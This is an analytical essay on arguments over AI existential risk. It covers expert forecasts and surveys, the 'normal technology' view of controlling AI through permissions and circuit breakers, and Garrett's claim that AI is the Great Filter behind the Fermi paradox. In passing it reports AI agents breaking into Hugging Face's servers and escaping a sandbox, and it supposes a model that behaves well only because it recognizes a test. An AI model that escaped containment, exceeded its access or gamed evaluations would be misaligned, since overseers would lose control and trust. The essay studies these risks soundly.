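Andrew Ng thought these arguments could be set aside because nobody had built the machine they concern. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and by early 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people may settle Mars one day, and centuries later it may be crowded and polluted, but nobody can do anything productive about that now. He was still using the comparison in March 2016, when Higginbotham (2016) reported it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

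The joke combines three claims: that hostile machines are hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, that nobody knows how to work on the problem yet, and that worrying about it draws attention from more urgent things. For Ng, the urgent issue was jobs, since he expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm labourers. One of these claims could be true and another false, because a danger might need early work even if it is distant, or be impossible to prepare for even if it is near.

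Ng based the first claim on machine translation. Programs had processed far more parallel Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had already made a longer case in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which appeared on the website Robohub less than three weeks after Musk's remark. Brooks wrote that a Roomba circles where it senses dirt but does not know that humans or houses exist. To harm people deliberately, he argued, a machine would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought that with spectacular luck we might have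 AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, but he expected a machine capable of deliberate harm to take centuries.

Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and many put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to show that everyone was guessing. That is a fair reading, but it applies equally to his own estimate of centuries.

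### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to replace individual guesses with a poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied, or 41 percent.

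| Answer | Share | Fellows | Correct if superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | by March 2026 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 | between 2026 and 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | after 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | never |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and reported in MIT Technology Review that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had never asked the experts whether AI was a threat, only when they thought superintelligent AI would arrive. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted as unworried. He and Dafoe suggested that an equally good headline would have been that 75 percent of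 experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Etzioni had criticized Bostrom for relying on surveys, but the two men's survey results hardly conflict on dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. Bostrom thought the medians gave too little weight to later dates. In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his own survey offered unique data.

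People who worried about AI had said before the survey that their concern did not depend on human-level machines arriving soon. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that such machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It argued for starting early because safety would require several decades of research and coordination.

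### An asteroid, and nothing to breathe

Russell answered Ng with two analogies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Companies are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, so he argued that a better comparison than overpopulation on Mars would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe.

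The asteroid example shows that distance alone is a poor reason to wait. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly how to stop it. Ng denied that we have comparable knowledge about hostile AI. A closer comparison would be a faint smudge on a photograph that might be an asteroid, seen before anyone had invented the rocket. It would still make sense to build a better telescope, but perhaps not to start a worldwide emergency project.

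The second analogy corrects a real fault in Ng's, because several rich companies were trying to build general AI in 2015, while nobody was shipping billions of people to Mars. However, settlers without air would discover the mistake on the first day. Mission planners know this, so somebody would deal with the air supply without a public campaign. AI developers also get quick feedback on many faults, but Russell fears faults that appear only after a machine has too much power for anyone to correct them.

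Dafoe and Russell also recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This is a selected example, though, and physicists have also been too optimistic. They have been promising practical fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s.

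### Twenty years of work and a 10 percent chance

How early to start safety work depends on how long the work takes, how likely the machine is to arrive before the work is finished, and how bad that would be. Suppose the work takes 20 years and the machine has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. For simplicity, suppose also that the machine's chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not already arrived, stays at about half a percent.

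| When work starts | Time the work takes | Work finished | Chance the machine comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 years | Year 20 | 10% |
| In 10 years | 20 years | Year 30 | 15% |
| In 20 years | 20 years | Year 40 | 19% |
| In 10 years, with better systems to study | 10 years | Year 20 | 10% |

In the first three rows, each year of delay adds nearly half a percentage point to the chance of being caught unprepared. If an unprepared arrival has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, a year's delay adds about one chance in 2,100 of losing eight billion people, or 3.8 million deaths on average. A thousand researchers at $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, or roughly $130 per death avoided. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million. Even if the chance of the machine arriving within 20 years were only 0.1 percent, the cost per death avoided would be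 about $12,500.

So distance alone would justify waiting only if the danger were extremely far off and this were fairly certain. Multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability should also make people uneasy, because a large enough disaster can justify almost any expense at almost any probability. The 0.1 percent figure is already well within the range where Ngo thought such reasoning should not support a major effort.

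The last row of the table is the best defence of Ng. If researchers who wait ten years can study real systems and finish in half the time, nothing is lost by waiting. If work done too early is useless, the $500 million a year is wasted. The case for starting in 2015 therefore depended less on when the machine would arrive than on whether Ng's second claim was right, that nobody knew how to work on the problem.

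That claim was partly right. Some early research on idealized agents has had little practical use, because engineers cannot write its conditions into a modern model. But in 2017, two years after Ng's interview, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They taught a simulated one-legged figure to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better, so nobody had to define a backflip. Christiano was worried about misaligned AI, and companies later used the method to train ChatGPT and its rivals. It made those products much more useful, so this safety research probably also sped up the race to build better ones.

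In 2026 the second claim, that researchers can't yet do useful work on the problem, is no longer credible. They may not be able to solve it for a superintelligence, but they can measure cheating by models, test whether models resist shutdown, and change how models are trained to see what difference it makes.

### How the dates have moved

Nobody has yet proved the 80 Fellows in Etzioni's survey wrong. None of them predicted superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without it. Most of their forecasts cannot be confirmed before 2041.

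The evidence behind Ng's and Brooks's confidence has held up much worse. Language models now translate between widely used languages about as well as many professionals. Ng was right that this needed a new idea, which came in 2017 with an architecture called the transformer. He is still right that people learn a language from far less text. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot like the Roomba, but researchers have since put a language model in charge of a robot dog. Whether such models have intentions in Brooks's sense is debatable, but they write plans, carry them out over days, and infer what their testers want. Robots with truly dexterous hands remain hard to build, but AI agents can break into computer systems without them, as some did at Hugging Face in July.

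Researchers have brought their forecasts forward too. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In each round, researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

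| Survey round | Researchers | Median date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the last round in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before most of the systems in this report existed. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation by 2098. That date and the one they gave for machines doing every task better and more cheaply are 56 years apart, though they should be close together, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The survey's authors do not know why the answers differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such wording effects significant and adds that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can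 achieve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gives later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, and the experts see a 25 percent chance that the date falls before 2039. Multiplying that by the 80 percent gives very roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI before 2039.

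These are forecasts of what panelists will say, which may differ slightly from what will be true. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier result that it had presented as a plain probability. The panel may also be too cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

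The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In its scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by about the end of 2027. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his best guess to around 2030. That is still far earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, partly because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

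Answers to a newer and much smaller poll were even more scattered. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 6 percent thought that superintelligence already existed, and only 13 percent thought it might be more than 25 years away. The sample is too small and different to compare directly with Etzioni's, but it is hard to imagine many of his Fellows saying within ten years that superintelligence already existed.

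### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a version of the objection that depends much less on when clever machines arrive. Their paper "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and learning to use it. People and organizations are usually slow at the last step. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to reorganize around electric motors. Laws, liability and painful experience slow down hospitals and banks where mistakes can do serious harm. A laboratory could therefore have a brilliant model long before anyone let it run anything important, and people would find many of its faults in the meantime.

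Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that people must out-think a machine to control it. They define power as the ability to change the world, and argue that a program's power depends on the access it has. Security engineers already know how to give each program only the permissions it needs, log what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. None of these safeguards has to be more intelligent than the program. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at forecasting politics, where chance limits accuracy, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. And people will have AI tools of their own, so their position differs from that of gorillas facing humans.

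This is a much better argument than the one about Mars because its reason for calm could still hold after a sudden advance in AI research. It also leads to practical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure and misuse, and they oppose drastic restrictions meant to guard against a superintelligence that may never appear.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They argued that people have adopted chatbots very quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. More importantly, they argued, a few companies could use AI to improve AI even if no hospital ever bought it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay the danger. They added that safeguards that work against a program about as capable as its overseers might fail against a far more capable one.

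Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they did not mean minor, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. They mainly disagreed about whether it was likely to be built and deployed that soon.

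Events in 2026 have not settled whether the danger is too distant to matter. Epoch AI's finding that the best models still fall short of an employee is consistent with slow adoption. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, because the company's servers were compromised even though it had not adopted OpenAI's research model. Ordinary security measures eventually stopped the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI had not applied them properly beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies applying such measures reliably, even under commercial pressure.

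### Attention

Ng's third claim, that the worry is a distraction, has lasted longer than the other two. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with AI's disruptive effects on society today. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that sceptics this November share that concern and also fear that doomsday talk will produce rules that favour the largest companies. It also quotes Yann LeCun, who considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger because AI will shape all the information people receive.

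"Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports experiments that tested this claim about attention on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. But governments have limited money and legislative time, so they might still neglect one problem while working on another.

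AI researchers seem able to worry about several risks at once. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 percent said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. They disagreed about slowing down, with 34 percent most optimistic about faster development, 34 percent about slower development, and 29 percent about the present speed.

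### What researchers say about extinction

Researchers have since answered the question Etzioni did not ask. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. The average was 18 percent because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 percent.

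People often shorten this result. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, so someone who expects machines to take over and treat people kindly could answer with a high probability. In other respects, the wording may matter less than critics suppose. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, and three produced a median of 5 percent and one produced 10.

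The response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent, before it removed people invited by mistake. With so few replies, nobody can rule out a large bias in either direction. On the extreme assumption that everyone who ignored the email thought the danger was negligible, so did the median person invited. The bias could also go the other way, since AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

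Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, made a different complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Another study, which Portfolio mentions, offers some support for this. When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. But a researcher can fear misinformation most and still think there is a 5 percent chance of something far worse.

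Other groups give very different estimates, partly for different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. IDM also cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was near 3 percent, while the superforecasters gave about 0.4 percent. Individual estimates vary even more, from Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent to LeCun's effective zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

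This November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a similar question about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, estimated the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some declined to give a number because they thought far too little is known.

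## Garrett's proposal that AI ends nearly every civilization

Even an 80 percent risk, the Chalmers mathematicians' highest figure, would leave too many surviving civilizations to explain why we have detected none. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester, proposes a much higher risk in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He suggests that AI ends almost all technological civilizations within a century or two of their learning to send radio signals.

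Garrett starts from the claim that AI advances faster than the ability to settle other planets. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing power. Settlement is slower because of limits on energy and materials, damage to the settlers' health, and the difficulty of governing people so far away. Garrett thinks machines could surpass humans within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. He expects every civilization to develop in this order, reaching superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone.

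He describes two such disasters. In the first, rival groups turn AI into a weapon before it is superintelligent, and its speed could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps to nuclear war. In the second, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers may see them as a waste of energy and space and remove them, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett considers whether people could make themselves useful by merging with the machines, but he doubts that a machine would gain much from a body that is slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

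From this he concludes that a typical civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he put the figure at less than 100 years. He counted from about 1960, when humans became able to communicate between stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive.

### The Drake equation

Garrett puts this lifetime into an equation by the American astronomer Frank Drake. According to Physics Today's *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, researchers generally regard Drake's 1960 project at Green Bank, West Virginia, as the first search for extraterrestrial civilizations. A year later he wrote down a way to estimate *N*, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

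*N* = *R* × *fₚ* × *nₑ* × *fₗ* × *fᵢ* × *fₜ* × *L*

| Term | Meaning | Garrett's value |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Stars that form in the Galaxy per year, on average | *R*, *fₚ* and *nₑ* multiplied: about 0.1 a year |
| *fₚ* | Fraction of stars with planets | |
| *nₑ* | Planets suitable for life in each such system | |
| *fₗ* | Fraction of suitable planets where life begins | *fₗ*, *fᵢ* and *fₜ* multiplied: about 0.1 |
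| *fᵢ* | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | |
| *fₜ* | Fraction of those where it develops radio technology | |
| *L* | Years for which a civilization sends out signals | 100 to 200 |

The astronomical terms give one new suitable planet every ten years. If one in ten of these planets eventually produces a civilization, a new civilization appears about once a century, so *N* is about 0.01 × *L*. If each civilization lasts a century or two, one or two exist at any time. We are one of them, so there is probably no other civilization to hear.

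The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the value of 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology. Garrett says that this is an optimistic value common among astronomers, and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. A value of one in a million would change the result completely.

| Life, intelligence and technology | Average lifetime | Civilizations at any time |
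|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 years | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 million years | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 200 years | 0.00002 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.1 |

In the last row, the Galaxy is usually empty even though civilizations survive for a million years on average. If biology is that difficult, we can explain the silence without an AI disaster.

Garrett could fairly answer that he chose the optimistic value because it works against his argument. If civilizations are short-lived, we should hear nothing even if life is common. This makes his proposal consistent with the silence, which is all his abstract claims, but it isn't a reason to believe that civilizations are short-lived.

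### Consistent with the silence, or supported by it

We can learn even less about lifetimes from the radio searches than the table suggests, because astronomers have examined so few stars. One search that Garrett cites covered 11,680 of them, and the Galaxy has at least 100 billion. If a million civilizations were transmitting, or one for every 100,000 stars, a search of that size would still miss all of them about nine times in ten. This is a rough estimate, since a very powerful transmitter would be detectable from much farther away. On Garrett's optimistic values, a million civilizations would mean an average lifetime of 100 million years, so we can hardly use a failed search of this kind to distinguish a lifetime of 200 years from one of 100 million.

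Garrett's later work shows that the calculation is weak evidence of what happens to civilizations. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he used the same equation and again got one or two civilizations from a period of 100 to 200 years. But this time the period was how long our instruments could detect a civilization, which might survive far longer.

In that model, a civilization's technology grows exponentially. We can detect the civilization once its signals are strong enough, until it switches to methods we don't know how to look for. Garrett assumes that its technology improves a millionfold in between, which takes about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 25 years, we have roughly 500 years to notice the civilization. If it doubles every five years, we have about 100, and if AI shortens the doubling time to one year, about 20. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts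 it with explanations that rely on self-destruction. He proposed this explanation for the silence and the one in which AI destroys civilizations within about 15 months of each other.

Evidence supports an explanation over its rivals only if the rivals make that evidence less likely. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that civilizations are rare because biology is hard, 5 percent confident that they are common but AI ends nearly all of them, and 45 percent confident that they are common and many of them last. The first two possibilities make a silent sky certain, and the third gives it a 10 percent chance. After observing a silent sky, this person should be 84 percent confident in hard biology, 8 percent in the AI disaster, and 8 percent in common, lasting civilizations. The AI explanation gains a little at the expense of lasting civilizations, but hard biology is still ten times as likely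 as the AI disaster.

### Bailey's attempt to rule out the alternatives

Garrett would have a stronger case if he could show that biological hurdles don't explain the Fermi paradox. Mark Bailey, who heads the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University in the United States, tried to do this a year earlier. Bailey (2023) wrote *Could AI be the Great Filter?* to persuade intelligence professionals to take the long-term risks of technology more seriously.

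Bailey relies on the Copernican principle, the assumption that the Earth is a typical planet of its kind. If it is, life should arise easily elsewhere, and the filter probably isn't in our past. Of the disasters that might lie ahead, he considers natural catastrophes too rare to be the filter, and climate change slow enough for a civilization to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and governments understand the danger of using them. That leaves technologies that are harder to control and less well understood, above all AI. He explains why AI would be so dangerous with Ngo's second species argument, using Neanderthals in place of gorillas. Modern humans interbred with Neanderthals, killed them and possibly ate them.

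The Copernican principle isn't enough to show that intelligent life is common because, as Bostrom pointed out, every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life arose, however rare such planets are. Bailey spends several pages on this kind of selection effect in connection with asteroids. An impact that had sterilized the Earth would have left nobody to find the crater, so the geological record makes such impacts look rarer than they are. But he doesn't apply the same reasoning to the origin of life. He also wrongly counts the effect against natural disasters as candidates for the filter. If the record understates how common they are, they are better candidates.

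Bailey adds a version of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose that humanity will end after either 100 billion people or 10¹⁸ people, and that both seem equally likely at first. You are roughly the 60 billionth person. That position is ordinary among 100 billion people but extremely early among 10¹⁸, so it seems to make the earlier end more likely. Bailey calculates that the larger population has about a one in a thousand chance, but he mistakenly divides by 10¹⁴. Using his own figure of 10¹⁸, the chance is about one in ten million. As he acknowledges, philosophers dispute the whole method, partly because it is unclear who counts as an observer. Even if the method works, it can't identify what would end humanity, so it is no more evidence for AI than for a virus or an asteroid.

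Bailey concedes that there is currently no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter. He reasonably suggests that finding an artificial intelligence in space, with no sign of the biological species that created it, would support this idea.

### Other roles for AI

AI appeared in explanations of the silence well before Bailey, often with a different outcome. *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), an essay on Ray Kurzweil's website, connected massive artificial intelligence with the answer to Fermi's question. Garrett cites Michael Timothy Bennett's *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021) alongside Bailey as a source for the idea that AI is the filter, but Bennett offers an explanation in which no civilization has to die. The more efficiently a sender compresses a message, the more it resembles random noise to anyone who doesn't know the method, so a very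 advanced intelligence might be transmitting all the time without our recognizing it.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), by Alex De Visscher, goes further in the opposite direction from Garrett. In most of its simulations of the Drake equation, artificial intelligence comes to dominate the Milky Way. De Visscher supposes that such machines would see a species like ours as neither a threat nor a resource, and would leave it alone. He admits that this part is speculative. All these accounts are, though, and it is hard to see how the radio data could favour Garrett's over the others.

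### From one unfinished case to every civilization

Garrett bases his figure for *L* on humanity alone. We know roughly when humanity began to use radio, but the end date is a forecast. We cannot tell how long civilizations usually survive from a single one that still exists and that AI may not threaten.

Garrett's assumption that AI comes before space settlement has some merit. On every planet, moving information takes much less energy than moving bodies, and radiation and distance make space hard for any living thing to cross. But the gap between the two could vary a great deal. A species on a smaller planet would need less powerful rockets, and one with a habitable neighbouring world might have a strong reason to build them early. Some species might also find computing less useful, or have one government with no rival to race against.

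Garrett's proposal requires events to have the same outcome in nearly every civilization, as well as the same order. He thinks it "probable" that all technological civilizations will seriously misjudge the effects of AI. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an otherwise sympathetic article on a blog about interstellar travel, objects to that word as "so soaked in our own outlook". *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) made the more general point that we know of no single lethal cause that works with near-perfect efficiency at the same stage on virtually every habitable planet. Gamma-ray bursts come closest, but even they may not be universal enough.

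*L* is an average lifetime, so a few long-lived civilizations can contribute more to it than all the short-lived ones combined. Suppose 999 civilizations in 1,000 die after 200 years, but the remaining one transmits for a billion years. The average lifetime is then about a million years, and on Garrett's values there should be 10,000 civilizations in the Galaxy today. For AI to keep the number down to one or two, no more than about one civilization in ten million could last a billion years.

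The number of civilizations alive today also doesn't explain why none has ever come here, which was Fermi's question. On Garrett's values, a new civilization arises every century, or 100 million over ten billion years if the rate is steady. A failure rate of 99.9999 percent would still leave a hundred survivors, any one of which could have filled the Galaxy with probes. Because Garrett assumes that life is common, his filter has to be much stronger. If life were rarer, a weaker filter would be enough, but it would explain less of the silence.

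*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), by Celia Blanco and colleagues, models ten possible futures for a civilization that starts on Earth. According to Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, the researchers ran each one 200 times over 1,000 years. In two of the ten, the civilization never collapsed. In others it collapsed and recovered, sometimes repeatedly, and the least stable civilization was technologically active for only 38 percent of its lifespan. The share that survived is weak evidence of how often real civilizations survive, because the researchers chose the scenarios, and they warn that their assumptions may not hold for other worlds. But the model does include recovery, whereas Garrett's single figure for *L* leaves out the possibility that a civilization that falls silent after 200 years becomes active again a thousand years later.

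### Would a second planet help?

Garrett wants humanity to become a multiplanetary species soon, partly so that if AI caused a catastrophe on one planet, people on the others might survive and learn from it. He also suggests using isolated outposts to test advanced AI without risking everyone.

Settling beyond Earth protects fairly well against war. A settlement that could feed itself and took no side in a nuclear war on Earth would have a good chance of surviving it. The settlement would have to be fully independent, though, since one that relied on spare parts from Earth would eventually fail without them.

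Settling other planets works much worse as a defense against a superintelligence. A reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that if people could work out how to reach a space colony, the machines would be there first. Garrett writes that machines would be especially well adapted to space exploration. A hostile machine might not even need a spacecraft, since it might be able to attack a colony's computers by radio, and a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Settlers would rely on those computers for air and water as well as for their work, while people on Earth could still breathe if the software failed.

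Remote test sites have a related weakness. A laboratory on Mars would isolate a machine better than the sandbox OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026, but researchers would still have to send the results home, and they would be testing the machine because somebody wanted to use it. If it behaved well on Mars only because it recognized the test, the distance would not have made it safer to use.

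Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets, so slowing AI down might also delay settlement. He gets his limit of 100 to 200 years by assuming that the disaster has to come before settlement. If settlements would not stop a superintelligence, he loses his reason for that limit. Civilizations could then remain at risk long after they had spread to several planets, and many would have lasted long enough to be noticed.

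### The call for regulation

Garrett also recommends strict international regulation of AI, including its military uses. He is not very hopeful, because governments want the strategic advantages of AI, some would break the rules, and the technology may change faster than the law. He says effective regulation may even be impossible, but concludes that the short lifetimes in his calculation make it urgent to try.

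Garrett's call for regulation would hold even if Earth were the only inhabited planet, because his reasons for fearing autonomous weapons and a superintelligence come from events and arguments on Earth. A one in ten chance that our own machines will kill us is by itself a reason to regulate them. Bailey's call for a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research likewise depends on whether AI would be a dangerous second species. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, published the same year, Bailey (2023) advised American intelligence agencies to make sure that AI systems are explainable, ethical and controllable before using them. His reason was that people do not understand the risks well.

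If the astronomical argument is right, regulation looks less promising. If 100 million civilizations had faced this danger and none had survived, many of them would presumably have thought of regulation too. Anyone who believed that should look for a precaution so unusual that almost no other civilization would have tried it. Garrett's advice to regulate AI makes more sense if AI is a serious danger that some civilizations survive, but then AI is not the Great Filter.

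Basing the advice on the lack of signals from other civilizations also carries a practical risk. If biologists found strong evidence that life almost never begins, Garrett's explanation for the lack of signals would be unnecessary. Some people might then conclude that AI was safe, though nothing about AI would have changed.

### The machines have to die too

Garrett's proposal works only if the machines disappear along with their makers, since machines that survived could spread and be seen. In his conclusions he refers to the end of both the biological and the post-biological civilization. A nuclear war could cause this, because machines that still depended on people for electricity and repairs would soon stop. But a war that ended industry and left survivors would not be enough, because the survivors could recover, as Bostrom argued.

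A superintelligence that deliberately removed its makers could be more thorough, but the machine itself would remain. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that it would need biological beings to support it, and he gives no particular reason why it would perish afterwards. Instead, he points out that astronomers have found no civilizations spanning whole star systems or galaxies, and says this reinforces the idea of a filter that stops technological civilizations within a few centuries. As an argument that the machines perish, this is circular, because their disappearance was supposed to explain why astronomers have found nothing.

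Neither disaster fully explains why we see no other civilizations, because the war might leave survivors who could rebuild, and the superintelligence would itself remain. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, accept that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but consider it more speculative that it would also threaten itself. They add that other home-grown threats, alone or combined, could limit civilizations to a similarly short lifetime. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) tries to fix the timing of the proposal by placing the decisive filter before machines can run industry in space by themselves, not merely before superintelligence. Civilizations would then have to fail while their machines still depended on the home planet.

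Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, gives a reason for the machines to stop. He expects the human population to collapse in less than 500 years, and thinks that intelligent species in general invent contraception, have too few children and eventually die out. In his account, their machines never become conscious and remain tools, so they stop once nobody is left to use them. This is speculative too, since a tool with a long-term task and the means to repair itself might keep running without an owner. It also gives Garrett little support, because the machines stop after their owners have died out and don't decide to get rid of them.

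## Why machines that replaced their makers should be visible

Robin Hanson objected to explanations like Garrett's about twelve years before Garrett published his, in a blog post about the Great Filter. He told readers to expect a substantial chance of some disaster that stops civilizations like ours from visibly using the resources of space, but added in parentheses that this disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

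*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the remark and explains the reasoning. (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI, a superintelligence whose aims are bad for people.) A machine that killed its makers and then spread would have got past the Great Filter, and an astronomer in another galaxy would see the results. So if AI usually ended civilizations this way, we should either see the machines or have been killed by them already.

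Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, had made the same point in a 2010 post called "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". She described two kinds of disaster that could ruin humanity but would not explain why we see no aliens. The first kind, such as an accident that destroyed space itself, would have destroyed us too if anyone else had caused it. The second leaves behind something that can colonize the stars, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at that than people are.

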